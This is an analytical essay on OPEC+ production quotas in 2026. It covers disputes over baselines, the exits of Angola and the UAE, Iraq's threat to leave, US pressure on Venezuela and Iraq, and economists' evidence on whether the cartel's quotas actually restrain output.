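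### Quotas during the Iran war

OPEC+ paused the increases for the first quarter of 2026. On March 1 it agreed to add 206,000 barrels a day in April, just as the American and Israeli war on Iran disrupted shipping from the Persian Gulf, Anil reported. The Gulf states export most of their oil through the Strait of Hormuz, and they had to stop pumping the oil they could not ship. By the end of April, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Kuwait were together producing 8.3 million barrels a day less than their quotas allowed, a shortfall of nearly half.

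Seven countries (the United Arab Emirates had left in May) continued to meet monthly and kept raising their quotas until September, when they completed the return of the 1.65 million barrels a day. They have held their quotas steady since. Their combined quota for December is 31.01 million barrels a day, including 10.48 million for Saudi Arabia, 9.95 million for Russia and 4.43 million for Iraq, according to Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026). Lee's *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels* (2026) reproduces the statement in which the seven repeat their commitment to "full conformity". With Brent at almost $118 a barrel at the end of October, most Gulf members were still well below their limits, The Straits Times' *OPEC+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026) reported. The war prevented them from selling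 more.

Output recovered quickly in October. OPEC+, including members without quotas, produced 41.23 million barrels a day, 97 percent of February's total, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (2026). Saudi Arabia reported producing 10.56 million, up from 8.37 million in September and slightly more than its quota. It supplied notably less to the market, so whether it overproduced depends once more on which figure one uses. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, adds that Iraq was producing over 300,000 barrels a day more than before the war. But exporters were relying on costly transfers between ships to get around the disruption, and he estimated that by mid-November Middle Eastern output was again 3 to 4 million barrels a day below its prewar level.

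Russia has not reached its quota since November 2025. In October, while Ukraine was attacking Russian energy installations, it produced 8.67 million barrels a day, about 1.3 million below its quota. With production that far below the quota, neither raising the quota nor reducing it modestly would change supply.

On November 29 the members postponed a review of their production capacity, which was meant to be the basis for new quotas, and left the existing quotas in place for the first quarter of 2027. Waters, in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, reports that Rystad Energy expects the 17 countries with quotas to produce 32.3 million barrels a day that quarter, below their combined quota of 34.45 million, and expects buyers to need only 28.5 million. These figures imply a surplus of 3.8 million barrels a day, though a Rystad analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious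 production capacity decision* (2026) put it at 1.5 million. On either estimate, the quotas are too high to support the price. If the demand forecast is right, OPEC+ would have to cut quotas by about 17 percent to match it, and the first 2 million barrels a day of that cut would not reduce output, because the countries are already expected to produce that much less than their quotas allow.

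## Disputes over baselines and the departure of members

In November 2026, OPEC+ postponed a capacity review that was meant to settle a long dispute over baselines, the reference levels it uses to calculate quotas. Angola and the United Arab Emirates had already left, partly because of this dispute, and Iraq was reportedly considering leaving too.

### How a baseline becomes a quota

When OPEC+ cuts output, it usually asks most countries to cut by the same percentage. A country's quota is its baseline minus that percentage. The percentage therefore determines the group's total output, while each member's share of that total depends on its baseline.

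Suppose five countries each have a baseline of 10 million barrels a day, and together they want to produce 40 million. Each may produce 80 percent of its baseline, or 8 million. One country then persuades the others to raise its baseline to 12.5 million. The baselines now add up to 52.5 million, so to keep the total at 40 million, each country may produce only about 76 percent of its baseline. The country with the new baseline gets 9.52 million, a gain of 1.52 million at the expense of the others, which get 7.62 million each.

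To get as large a quota from its old baseline, the country would have had to persuade the group to cut by less than 5 percent instead of 20. The other members' output would have risen too, and the price would have fallen.

If baselines depend on capacity, a country can raise its baseline by drilling. In the example, adding 2.5 million barrels a day of capacity raises a country's quota by 1.52 million, so the investment may be profitable even though some of the new capacity sits idle. Claiming capacity that does not exist is cheaper still, much as some governments may have inflated their oil reserves in the 1980s. But if all five countries raise their baselines to 12.5 million, each may produce only 64 percent of that, or 8 million, the same as before. Any country that drilled has then paid for wells it cannot use. Countries that exaggerated can still produce only 10 million, so their official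 cut of 36 percent is really a cut of 20 percent.

OPEC+ can avoid this by using past output as the baseline, as it did for most countries in April 2020. But then a country that has since expanded cannot use its new capacity, while one whose fields have declined keeps a quota it cannot fill. The Emirates complained about the first problem, and OPEC+ lowered Angola's quota when it tried to correct the second.

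### The Emirates' objection in 2021

The Emirates' baseline under the 2020 agreement was 3.168 million barrels a day. By 2021 it could produce about 4 million. In early July 2021, Saudi Arabia and Russia proposed that OPEC+ raise output by 400,000 barrels a day each month and extend the agreement from April 2022 to the end of 2022. The Emirates accepted the increases but would not agree to the extension without a higher baseline. It wanted about 3.8 million, close to what it had produced during the price war of April 2020.

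The Emirates' energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, argued that the old baseline of 3.168 million barrels a day was unfair because it left about a third of the country's capacity idle, a larger share than other members were holding back. After the 23 percent cut of 2020, that baseline gave a quota of 2.44 million, while a baseline of 3.8 million would have given 2.93 million. The old baseline would have allowed 2.93 million only if the cut had been under 8 percent.

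The Emirates' objection blocked the deal, and OPEC+ abandoned the talks on July 5. On July 18 the members agreed to raise the Emirates' baseline to 3.5 million barrels a day from May 2022, about half the increase it had asked for. They also raised the baselines of Saudi Arabia and Russia by 500,000 each, to 11.5 million, and those of Iraq and Kuwait by 150,000 each. The Emirates received only a fifth of the total increase of 1.63 million barrels a day, and its share of the group's baselines rose from about 7.2 to 7.7 percent. Russia's new baseline probably exceeded the amount of crude it could produce.

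The Emirates had reasons beyond fairness to hurry. Its national oil company was investing heavily to reach a capacity of 5 million barrels a day by 2030, a deadline it later moved up to 2027. A government that expects demand for oil to decline will want to sell its reserves while they are still valuable. Outside observers also saw a wider rivalry with Saudi Arabia, which had begun pressing foreign companies to move their regional headquarters to Riyadh, at Dubai's expense.

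### Angola leaves after a lower quota

Angola's offshore fields were ageing, and its output had fallen from nearly 2 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 1.1 million in 2023. Its quota was still 1.455 million in June 2023, when OPEC+ reduced it to 1.28 million for the following year, subject to a check by three consultancies. At the same meeting, OPEC+ raised the United Arab Emirates' quota by 200,000 barrels a day.

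On November 30, after the consultancies had reported, OPEC+ lowered Angola's quota again, to 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola had asked for 1.18 million, and its representative, Estevão Pedro, said it would produce that much regardless. Three weeks later the oil minister, Diamantino Azevedo, announced that Angola was leaving because it gained nothing from membership. Angola left on January 1, 2024.

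The dispute was over 70,000 barrels a day, less than 0.1 percent of world supply, and Angola has not produced the extra oil since. Its output averaged about 1.1 million barrels a day in 2024 and fell further in 2025, so the quota was holding back little or nothing. A more plausible reason for leaving is that Angola needed foreign companies to invest in new wells, and a low quota might have made them doubt that they could use those wells. Angola may also have feared that a lower quota would be hard to reverse. Nigeria, whose quota OPEC+ had also cut in June, won back part of the cut in November and stayed.

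### The Emirates leave in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1. It said it was leaving to prioritize expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*.

The quota had become expensive for the Emirates. It put its capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quota was about 3.4 million, or about 70 percent of that. Saudi Arabia's quota in May was 10.23 million, according to Petroleum Economist, or about 85 percent of the 12 million it says it can produce. At the Saudi percentage, the Emirates could have produced about 700,000 barrels a day more.

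Outside accounts of the UAE's decision to leave OPEC give different weight to oil and politics. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* attributes it to anger at quotas set under Saudi leadership. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, writes that the departure shocked the markets, although years of growing tension had signalled it. Внешнеэкономические связи's *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (2026), a Russian article that draws on Reuters, says the Emirates left because it felt other Arab states had not done enough to protect it from Iranian attacks during the war.

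These explanations are compatible. The Emirates had made the same complaint about quotas five years earlier, so the dispute explains why it wanted to leave, but not why it chose April 2026. The war may have weakened the political reasons for staying. It also made leaving less risky, because Saudi Arabia was struggling to ship the oil it already had and could hardly respond by flooding the market, as it had in 1986 and 2020.

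The International Energy Agency expects the Emirates' oil output to exceed 5 million barrels a day in 2027, Zawya reports. That may include condensate and other liquids that the quota never covered, so the increase in crude may be smaller than it looks. Without the Emirates, OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35 to 31 percent, according to EIA data in *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (Times of Oman, 2026). The remaining members would have to cut more deeply to have the same effect on the price.

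### The review of members' capacity

By then OPEC+ had hired DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas firm that advises oil companies and governments on reserves, to estimate each member's maximum sustainable production capacity. OPEC+ would use the estimates to set baselines for 2027. In mid-November OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, called the assessment the first "independent and objective process" for establishing capacity, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

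News reports describe the firm's method only in outline, but any such estimate depends on what "sustainable" means. The EIA, for example, defines spare capacity as output that a country can start within 30 days and keep up for at least 90. A country that can pump at a high rate for a month may not manage it for a year, because reservoir pressure drops and equipment needs maintenance.

A country's capacity also depends on which equipment one counts. If its wells can produce 5.5 million barrels a day, its plants can process 5.2 million, and its pipelines, ports and refineries can take only 4.9 million, then its capacity measured by the oil it can deliver is 4.9 million. Its government may prefer one of the higher figures, particularly if a new pipeline is under construction.

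The war made capacity harder to assess. Petroleum Economist estimates that Iraq produced 1.4 million barrels a day in May 2026, against a quota of 4.33 million, because it could not export the rest. Nobody proposed to treat 1.4 million as Iraq's capacity, but once the assessors disregard one temporary shortfall, they have to decide which others to disregard. Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy said in Hürriyet Daily News that "every country with a production shortfall has a credible argument" that it is temporary. Russia could make this argument about the damage from Ukrainian attacks, although a strict review might lower its baseline.

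*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported a preliminary capacity assessment for Iraq of 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considered this too low, and Kazakhstan objected to its own figure for the same reason. Bloomberg instead reported an assessed capacity of 5 million for Iraq and an Iraqi claim of 5.2 million.

Iraq's quota for December is 4.43 million barrels a day, about 90 percent of the preliminary estimate of its capacity. At the same percentage, a capacity of 5.2 million would give it a quota of 4.7 million. The extra 270,000 barrels a day would be worth about $9 billion a year at the late-November Brent price of about $91, if the added supply did not lower that price. Iraq has long argued that it needs such revenue to rebuild the country.

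Yet Iraq was asking for much more than this. It was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day, according to The National's *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). That exceeds even the capacity Iraq reportedly claims, so the quota would not limit its output. The figure may have been an opening bid. In *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, Johnston (2026) writes that the capacity estimate Iraq wants is unreasonably high.

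Kazakhstan's objection is easier to understand. It was already producing 1.86 million barrels a day in May, 270,000 above its quota under the old baselines. In a capacity review, that output counts as evidence of what the country can produce, so Kazakhstan could gain a higher baseline partly because it had ignored its quota. An honest review can make it harder to claim capacity that does not exist, but it does not prevent gains of this kind, and it still rewards countries for building capacity they do not need.

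On November 29 the members failed to agree on baselines. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that Iraq had challenged the findings and that the talks were difficult. Al-Monitor reported that some countries asked for more time with the consultants, until the end of March 2027, and that OPEC+ put off the decision to June 6, 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow. The official statement did not list the quotas for 2027, contrary to the group's usual practice. Johnston notes that it also omitted the October 2022 cuts, which are technically still in force.

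### American pressure on Venezuela and Iraq

Two days before that meeting, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had encouraged Venezuela and Iraq to consider leaving OPEC. Its article, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *US pushed Venezuela and Iraq to leave OPEC* (2026), relies on ten unnamed people familiar with the matter. American officials wanted both countries to produce more oil and attract more investment, and some worried that quotas would eventually hinder this.

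The United States had considerable power over the governments of Venezuela and Iraq. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Washington took control of the country's access to state funds. Iraq's oil revenue has passed through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York since the 2003 invasion.

Five of the sources said State Department officials talked with Venezuelan officials in Washington about Venezuela leaving OPEC. The United States also prevented Venezuela from paying its annual dues, according to the report, arguing that the money had more important uses. OPEC divides its budget equally among its members, so each pays about 2.8 million euros regardless of output. Two people said the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, intervened in the summer and persuaded the administration not to press Venezuela further. In August Trump said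 the decision was up to Venezuela.

Two people said that while Exxon Mobil and Chevron were planning large investments in Iraq, American officials encouraged Prime Minister Ali Faleh al-Zaidi to take the country out of OPEC. They said he raised the idea at a government meeting, but the oil ministry persuaded him to stay and perhaps seek a higher quota.

The State Department did not answer the question about the dues. It confirmed that it reviews Venezuela's requests to spend the money, and said that lower-level officials might have raised the subject of OPEC with Venezuela, though senior officials had not. It also said that its talks with Iraq had been about energy infrastructure. The reply does not refute most of the Reuters account. The claim about the Saudi intervention is less certain because it depends on two anonymous sources, and neither the Saudi government nor OPEC commented.

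Venezuela currently has no quota, so its departure would not immediately free any oil. Blocking its dues was also a poor way to encourage it to leave, because under OPEC's statute a withdrawal takes effect only when the member has met its financial obligations. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, adds that OPEC does not plan to expel Venezuela for failing to pay, according to two sources in the organization.

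### Iraq's threat to leave

In June, a month after the Emirates left, Iraq had threatened to leave unless OPEC raised its quota significantly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iraq threatens to leave OPEC if oil quota isn't raised*. On November 30, the day after the failed meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering leaving or suspending its membership. A senior Iraqi energy official said the country was leaning towards suspension, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026).

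The oil ministry denied this within hours. It called its position on the capacity review "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026), and said that no country had pressured Iraq to leave. That contradicts the Reuters account of American encouragement only if encouragement counts as pressure. The ministry itself had reportedly argued for staying all along. Some members of Iraq's governing coalition favour leaving because they think Saudi Arabia and Russia dominate the group.

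On December 1 the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that OPEC was not breaking up (Rahman 2026, *Opec is not breaking up, says Saudi energy minister*). The next day Lee (2026) reported in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* that Iraq was still committed to the group's unity and that the talks with the consultants would continue. On December 4 OPEC's secretary general published an article on what an oil market without OPEC could mean.

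Iraq has so far remained a member and has not dropped its demand. It has strong reason not to withdraw its threat to leave until the consultants finish their work, since its departure would be harder for the other members to absorb than Angola's was. Iraq's quota is about a seventh of the combined quota of the seven countries that set output each month.

### Unanimity and free exit

OPEC's rules make such threats effective. Under its statute (OPEC, 2012), each full member has one vote, and all decisions except procedural ones must be unanimous. Resolutions normally take effect after 30 days, during which a member can still object. The statute has no article on penalties, suspension or expulsion, and members could fine a country for overproducing only if that country voted for the fine.

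The unanimity requirement also pushes baselines up. A country can block an agreement until it gets a higher baseline, and the others can demand increases in return, as they did in 2021. Reductions are much harder to agree on because the country whose baseline is cut has to consent. Angola left OPEC after disputing its reduction.

A majority vote would not solve this by itself, since an outvoted member can withdraw. When Qatar left at the start of 2019 to concentrate on natural gas, OPEC (2018) described withdrawal as a sovereign right that needs no approval from other members. Under the 2012 statute, a withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year. Qatar and Angola gave notice in December, so they waited less than a month. The Emirates gave three days' notice in April and left without waiting until January 2027, as the 2012 rule would have required. Members can also suspend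 their membership, although the statute does not mention it. Indonesia did so in November 2016 rather than cut about 37,000 barrels a day.

Rejoining OPEC is harder than leaving it because a former member needs the votes of three-quarters of the full members, including all five founders. Any one founder can therefore keep it out.

In the five-producer example from Texas, suppose that members can leave the agreement freely and that none of the five can produce more than 15 million barrels a day. A producer that leaves pumps all it can, and the remaining members choose the output that earns them the most together.

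| Members remaining | Output of each member (million barrels a day) | Price | Each member earns ($ million a day) | Each producer outside earns ($ million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 | $60 | 500 | none outside |
| Four | 10.6 | $52.50 | 452 | 638 |
| Three | 11.7 | $45 | 408 | 525 |
| Two | 13.75 | $37.50 | 378 | 413 |
| None | no members | $35 | no members | 375 |

The first producer to leave gains $138 million a day, because the others keep supporting the price while it sells as much as it can. The second gains $73 million, and the third only $4 million. Real exporters differ in size and can't all expand by half, so many would gain less. A country with no spare capacity, such as Angola, can't raise its output and so wouldn't gain in this way.

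Members' freedom to leave also limits how severely the group can punish overproduction. A member will accept a penalty only if staying is still better than leaving. In the example, leaving is already better than obeying the quota, so even a small fine would give the member another reason to leave. OPEC+'s compensation schedules avoid this problem by letting a country postpone its cuts indefinitely.

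The remaining members could threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone left. All five would then produce 15 million barrels a day and earn $375 million each, so the producer that left would earn less than it had as a member. But the other four would earn $452 million each if they kept limiting output without it. They would each lose $77 million a day by carrying out the threat, and the producer that wants to leave knows this. After the Emirates left in May, the seven countries that had been setting output with them kept meeting every month.

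## Whether the quotas have held output down

Iraq's threats and the Emirates' departure suggest that quotas matter to the governments that receive them, but researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the quotas have reduced output by much. Counting overproduction does not settle the question, because a country can exceed its quota and still produce less than it would have without one.

Suppose each of the five producers in the Texas example has a quota of 10 million barrels a day and pumps 12 million. Their total of 60 million is above the combined quota of 50 million, but the quotas have still held output down if the producers would have pumped more than 60 million without them.

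| Compared with | Total output (million barrels a day) | The actual 60 million is |
|---|---|---|
| The quotas | 50 | 20 percent higher |
| Five producers with no agreement | 83 | 28 percent lower |
| Many producers too small to affect the price | 100 | 40 percent lower |

Unlike the five, very small producers ignore the effect of their own output on the price and keep pumping more until the price falls to their cost of $10.

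All five producers in this example are exceeding their quotas, yet together they hold back about 23 million barrels a day. But if they had set quotas of 17 million each, they could all have complied without holding back anything. Studies of OPEC compare output with different benchmarks, which explains a good part of their disagreement.

### Colgan's four tests

The political scientist Jeff Colgan published a detailed case against the quotas' effectiveness in 2014. In his view, a group that does not restrict its members' output is not a cartel, regardless of price, so he studied output rather than prices. A correlation between quotas and prices is also hard to interpret, because low prices may lead OPEC to cut quotas and lower quotas may raise prices.

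He first compared countries' output in the five years before they joined OPEC with their output in the five years after. If membership restrained them, their output growth should have slowed, but on average it continued at almost the same rate. This is weak evidence about quotas because eight of the nine countries that had joined the five founders did so between 1961 and 1975, before OPEC adopted national quotas. For much of that time, foreign companies decided how much to pump. Only Angola's entry and Ecuador's return, both in 2007, took place under the quota system.

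Colgan compared output with quotas month by month from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a group overproduced 96 percent of the time. Together, its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya produced in 2009. When members stayed within their quotas, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

OPEC's total output exceeded its total quota in 96 percent of months, roughly 320 out of 333. This figure is commonly misread as the share of commitments that members broke. A month counts however small the excess, and some members may have complied while others did not. The total can also hide cheating, as it did in 1985, when deep Saudi cuts offset the other members' overproduction. Colgan also counted members separately, and all but two overproduced more than 80 percent of the time.

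The 10 percent is probably somewhat too high, because Colgan used the EIA's output figures, which include condensate.

OPEC might also expect some cheating and set its quotas lower to allow for it. Colgan therefore checked whether output changed when quotas did. For the nine main members as a group, changes in quotas accounted for at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in output (R-squared = 0.018). Among individual members, only Libya and Algeria showed a statistically significant link between quotas and output.

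That number looks devastating, but even an obedient country could score as low. James Smith (2003), in *Inscrutable OPEC?*, calculated that OPEC had revised its quotas only once every 7.6 months on average, so in most months there was no change for a member to follow. Take a country whose quota rises or falls by 100,000 barrels a day every eight months, and which always complies. Storms and repairs also move its output up or down by a typical 100,000 barrels a day each month. If it makes the whole adjustment at once, quota changes account for about 6 percent of the variation in its output. If it makes half at once and half a month later, they account for only 1.5 percent. (The objection has less force for nine countries added together, since their accidents partly cancel out.)

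Governments may also change their output before OPEC changes their quotas. When the price of oil collapsed in the second half of 2008, most of OPEC's output changes came before the main quota changes. Colgan concluded that the quotas only ratified what governments had already decided. Output outside OPEC fell by more than a million barrels a day in the same months, and Saudi Arabia was the only OPEC member to make an especially large cut.

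Colgan considered depletion rates his strongest evidence, because delays of a month or two should not matter over thirty years. A country's depletion rate is its annual output divided by its proven reserves. He compared 42 oil-producing countries over the three decades from 1980. OPEC's members depleted their oil more slowly than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant once he allowed for world economic growth, reserves per person, investment risk, type of government, war and sanctions. Adding OPEC membership to these factors raised the share of variation his model explained only from 37.3 to 37.6 percent.

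On this view, the Gulf monarchies pump slowly because they have a lot of oil and few people, and would do so without OPEC. That is plausible, since such a country can meet its budget without producing as much as possible. But a country with decades of oil left also has more reason to join in limiting output, because it gains more from a higher price. By controlling for reserves per person, Colgan may therefore have removed part of the effect he was looking for. The reserve figures are also unreliable, given how suddenly they grew in the 1980s, though he got much the same result with alternative measures.

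Leaving out Saudi Arabia, OPEC's members produced 6.6 percent less than Colgan's model predicted from the other factors. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could still be large enough to matter. In 2009 it came to 1.6 million barrels a day, or 2 percent of the world market. Colgan doubted that so little oil could have a major effect on the price, even if OPEC caused the shortfall. But De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, estimates that a 1 percent rise in price reduces world demand by only about 0.16 percent. At that rate, removing 2 percent of supply would raise the price by about 12 percent if no other producer filled the gap. Others would fill some of it, so the real effect would be smaller.

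Saudi Arabia showed more restraint than the other members, but its result fell just short of statistical significance. Colgan accepts that the Saudis probably have power over the oil price, but he thinks they use it alone.

The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, takes a similar view and calls OPEC "more a political club than an effective oil cartel". Its own evidence is that from 1993 to 2022 output in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Emirates was rarely more or less volatile than in the United States. This is weak evidence, because volatility doesn't measure how much oil a country holds back. If Saudi Arabia could produce 12 million barrels a day but produced a steady 8 million, it would be holding back a third of its capacity.

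### The benefits of looking like a cartel

Colgan argues that OPEC's members keep meeting, even if the quotas do little, because they benefit from the belief that they control the price of oil. A government can take credit at home when the price rises, as supporters of Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, and foreign governments give its diplomats more attention.

To test this, Colgan looked at which countries sent diplomats to which others between 1945 and 2000, allowing for military strength, distance, alliances, oil production and other influences. On average, an OPEC member hosted diplomats from nine more countries than a comparable oil producer outside the group, about the same difference that having nuclear weapons made.

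Ecuador joined OPEC in 1973, and within two years eleven more countries had sent representatives there and one had withdrawn its own. No new country sent a representative after Ecuador suspended its membership in 1992. Ecuador rejoined in 2007 and gained eighteen embassies or consulates over the next five years. Angola also joined in 2007 and celebrated with full-page advertisements in The Economist.

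Colgan doesn't think OPEC's members are necessarily lying about their power. They gain from other people's belief in it and have no reason to correct that belief. Oil traders understand the market better, but they mainly want to know what Saudi Arabia will do, and OPEC meetings give them clues. Oil company executives are happy to have somebody else to blame for high prices.

This would also explain why countries have tended to join when oil was expensive and leave when it was cheap. If membership meant giving up sales, members would lose the most revenue when prices were high. But high prices also make an exporter richer and more interesting to foreign governments, whether or not it belongs to OPEC. Ecuador joined in one oil boom and rejoined in another, so some of those embassies might have opened anyway. Colgan controlled for trade and oil production, which reduces this problem but doesn't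 remove it.

Even if the diplomatic benefits are real, the quotas could still work. A group that actually raised the price of oil would presumably have at least as much prestige as one that only seemed to.

### Whether members act together

Smith warned in 2003 that the usual statistical tests were too weak to tell whether OPEC was a cartel. The most direct test compares the price of oil with the cost of producing one more barrel. The two should be equal under perfect competition, while a cartel keeps the price above that cost.

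If Saudi Arabia, with 12 percent of world output, acted alone to limit its production and maximize its profit, its cost for one more barrel should be about 84 percent of the price under Smith's assumptions about how buyers and other producers respond. Without a restriction, it should be 100 percent. Estimates of that cost have a typical error of about half, so they cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. Smith's formula implies that a test comparing cost with price would detect the Saudi restriction only about one time in ten. If there were no restriction, the test would still wrongly indicate one about one time in twenty.

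A test can easily miss a cartel. The American oil states are known to have limited their output together, but Smith recalls that the economist Gary Libecap, using another common method, found no sign that Texas had acted as their swing producer. Smith also found plain errors in the literature on OPEC. A. F. Alhajji and David Huettner had rejected the idea that OPEC maximized its members' joint profit, but one of their figures implies that OPEC produced an impossible 119 percent of the world's oil in early 1983.

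Smith's own test, which does not require estimating costs, counts how often a country's output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of its group's. Among competing producers this should happen about half the time, because each has its own accidents and discoveries. It should happen more often in a cartel run like a single company, which would keep moving production to the cheapest fields. It should happen less often in a cartel whose members must negotiate every change, because they can more easily agree that everybody will cut than that one country will give up sales to another.

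In monthly figures from 1973 to 2001, an OPEC member's output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of OPEC's 33.0 percent of the time. For producers outside OPEC, compared with the rest of the non-OPEC world, the figure was 45.8 percent. Smith concluded that OPEC was a "bureaucratic cartel", whose members cooperate but find it hard to agree. He found no clear evidence that Saudi Arabia played a special role.

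After OPEC introduced quotas in 1982, individual members' output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of OPEC's less often, at least in the monthly figures. To Smith, this suggests that the quotas made agreement harder, because all members now had to accept an explicit share for each country. Iraq's output moved against the rest of OPEC's in 30.8 percent of quarters while it had a quota, and in 50 percent after it became exempt in 1998.

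Smith's method compares how OPEC members and other producers move, so it cannot measure how much oil OPEC kept off the market. Smith says it does not establish whether cooperation raised prices or profits. It also relies on changes in demand having been fairly small. Countries with spare capacity might all cut output when orders fell, even without an agreement, an objection Colgan makes to such evidence in general. The Iraqi figures are harder to explain that way, but the period after 1998 covers only about 14 quarters, and United Nations sanctions also affected Iraq's exports during that time.

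### Low-cost oil left in the ground

If all oil producers competed and none could affect the price, they would use up the cheapest oil first. *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, a 2019 study by Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, measured how far production departed from that order, using records of 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014. A barrel from Ghawar, the giant Saudi field, cost about $3 to produce, compared with $12 for offshore fields in Norway and $24 for shale in North Dakota.

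For each year, the calculation starts with the cheapest field, adds as much oil as that field could plausibly produce, then moves to the next cheapest, and stops when the total equals the world's actual output. It caps most fields at 10 percent of their reserves a year.

OPEC supplied about half of the world's oil in the 1970s, but in the least-cost calculation it supplies more than 90 percent, nearly all from two parts of Ghawar and one Kuwaiti field. Asker and colleagues put the total cost of actual production at about $2.5 trillion, of which $744 billion was avoidable. They attribute between $105 billion and $163 billion of the avoidable cost to OPEC's market power, and the rest to causes such as war, taxes and inefficiency within countries.

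This is strong evidence that low-cost producers held back oil, but it does not isolate the effect of the quotas. The figures begin twelve years before OPEC introduced quotas. A Gulf government might also leave oil in the ground for later generations, or because restraint raises its own profit whatever the other members do. The calculation also keeps world output at its actual level, so it cannot show whether the world would have used more oil without OPEC.

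The same data give some support to Colgan. Although OPEC's reserves in 2014 would have lasted 19 years at that year's rate of production, and those of other countries only 10, Nigeria, an OPEC member, was using up its oil as fast as Norway. Canada had 43 years left, compared with 18 for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure depends heavily on which reserves are counted, because the study put the recoverable oil in the country's active fields at 74 billion barrels, less than a third of what the government declared.

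A later paper by some of the same economists, *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024), lets total output change as well. It estimates that fully competitive producers would have pumped 32 billion barrels in 2012, when the world produced 29 billion, a difference of about 8 million barrels a day. However, the competitive market in this estimate also has no taxes, subsidies or political interference, so only part of the difference is due to OPEC. In 2012 OPEC had a ceiling but no national quotas, which makes it even harder to attribute the lower output to quotas.

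De Cannière models OPEC as a group that may take full account of its effect on the price, or only partial account because its members fail to coordinate. The model's estimates suggest that OPEC used market power between 1990 and 2019 but could have been about five times as effective at coordinating output. This agrees with Smith's view that OPEC is neither a competitive industry nor a well-run cartel.

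The model also suggests that OPEC coordinates better when demand is booming. If so, the quotas may not be the main reason for OPEC's power. OPEC usually cuts quotas when demand is weak, and it had no national quotas for most of the period before 2014 when oil sold for around $100 a barrel.

### Market reactions and spare capacity

Oil traders lose money if they misjudge supply, so their reactions to OPEC's announcements are also informative. *The macroeconomic effects of oil supply news* (Känzig, 2020) collected 119 announcements from 1983 to 2017 and measured how much the price of oil for later delivery changed on the day of each one. The variance of these changes was more than three times as high as on similar days without an announcement. The price rose by about 2 percent when OPEC announced a cut of 500,000 barrels a day in December 2006. It fell by about 10 percent in November 2014,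 when OPEC left its ceiling unchanged although many observers had expected a cut.

These price changes reflect the difference between OPEC's decision and what traders expected the day before. The price should not move when OPEC announces a cut if everybody already expected it or if nobody believes OPEC will carry it out. So the size of the reaction does not measure how much oil the quotas hold back.

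Känzig found that after OPEC announcements that led traders to expect less oil, world production fell gradually and stocks rose. This is evidence against the idea that OPEC's decisions mean nothing, but the restraint may still have come mainly from Saudi Arabia. Colgan compares OPEC's announcements to those of a White House press secretary, who has no power but reveals what the president is thinking.

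In November 2001, OPEC promised to cut output if other producers did the same. The expected price of oil fell, because traders took the condition as a sign of a coming price war.

Supply news also leaves many price movements unexplained. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Känzig's work, supply news helped push prices down in 2014 but contributed little to their rapid rise between 2003 and 2008, when demand was the main cause. Känzig adds up daily price changes to get a monthly figure. *How to Construct Monthly VAR Proxies Based on Daily Futures Market Surprises* challenges this practice and questions whether the result isolates news about supply.

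OPEC prefers to describe its role as stabilizing the market. *OPEC at 60* examines that claim for 1990 to 2018 by simulating a market in which OPEC keeps no cushion of spare capacity. The comparison is useful, but price stability is separate from the average price. When the world suddenly loses supply, Saudi Arabia can limit the price increase if it has enough idle wells. But it has those wells because it normally produces less than it could, which tends to keep the price higher in ordinary years. OPEC's spare capacity could therefore make the price of oil both steadier and higher on average.

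### Whether the findings hold for OPEC+

Colgan's data end around 2009, before Russia joined the agreements and OPEC+ made its largest cuts. The average overproduction of 10 percent in those data no longer describes the group well, since its output has at times been below its combined quotas. But much of this compliance was involuntary, as compliance often was before 2009.

Quotas and output fell together in May 2020. A study that included that month would probably find a stronger link between them than Colgan did, but it would have to separate the effect of the agreement from that of the pandemic. American output also fell that month, even though no one had ordered a cut, because many wells were losing money. Saudi wells were still profitable at those prices, so the agreement probably reduced Saudi output, at least while there was room to store the oil.

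Some newer research covers part of this period. De Cannière finds that OPEC's coordination has generally improved since the 1990s, though the data end in 2019. In a 2024 paper covering the years to 2021, Asker and colleagues count Russia and the other partners as part of OPEC from 2017. They estimate that market power has prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions since 1970. At roughly 0.55 tonnes a barrel, that is about 120 billion barrels of oil, or more than 6 million a day. Like the estimate for 2012, this one uses an ideal competitive market as its baseline, so it also includes more than the effect of quotas.

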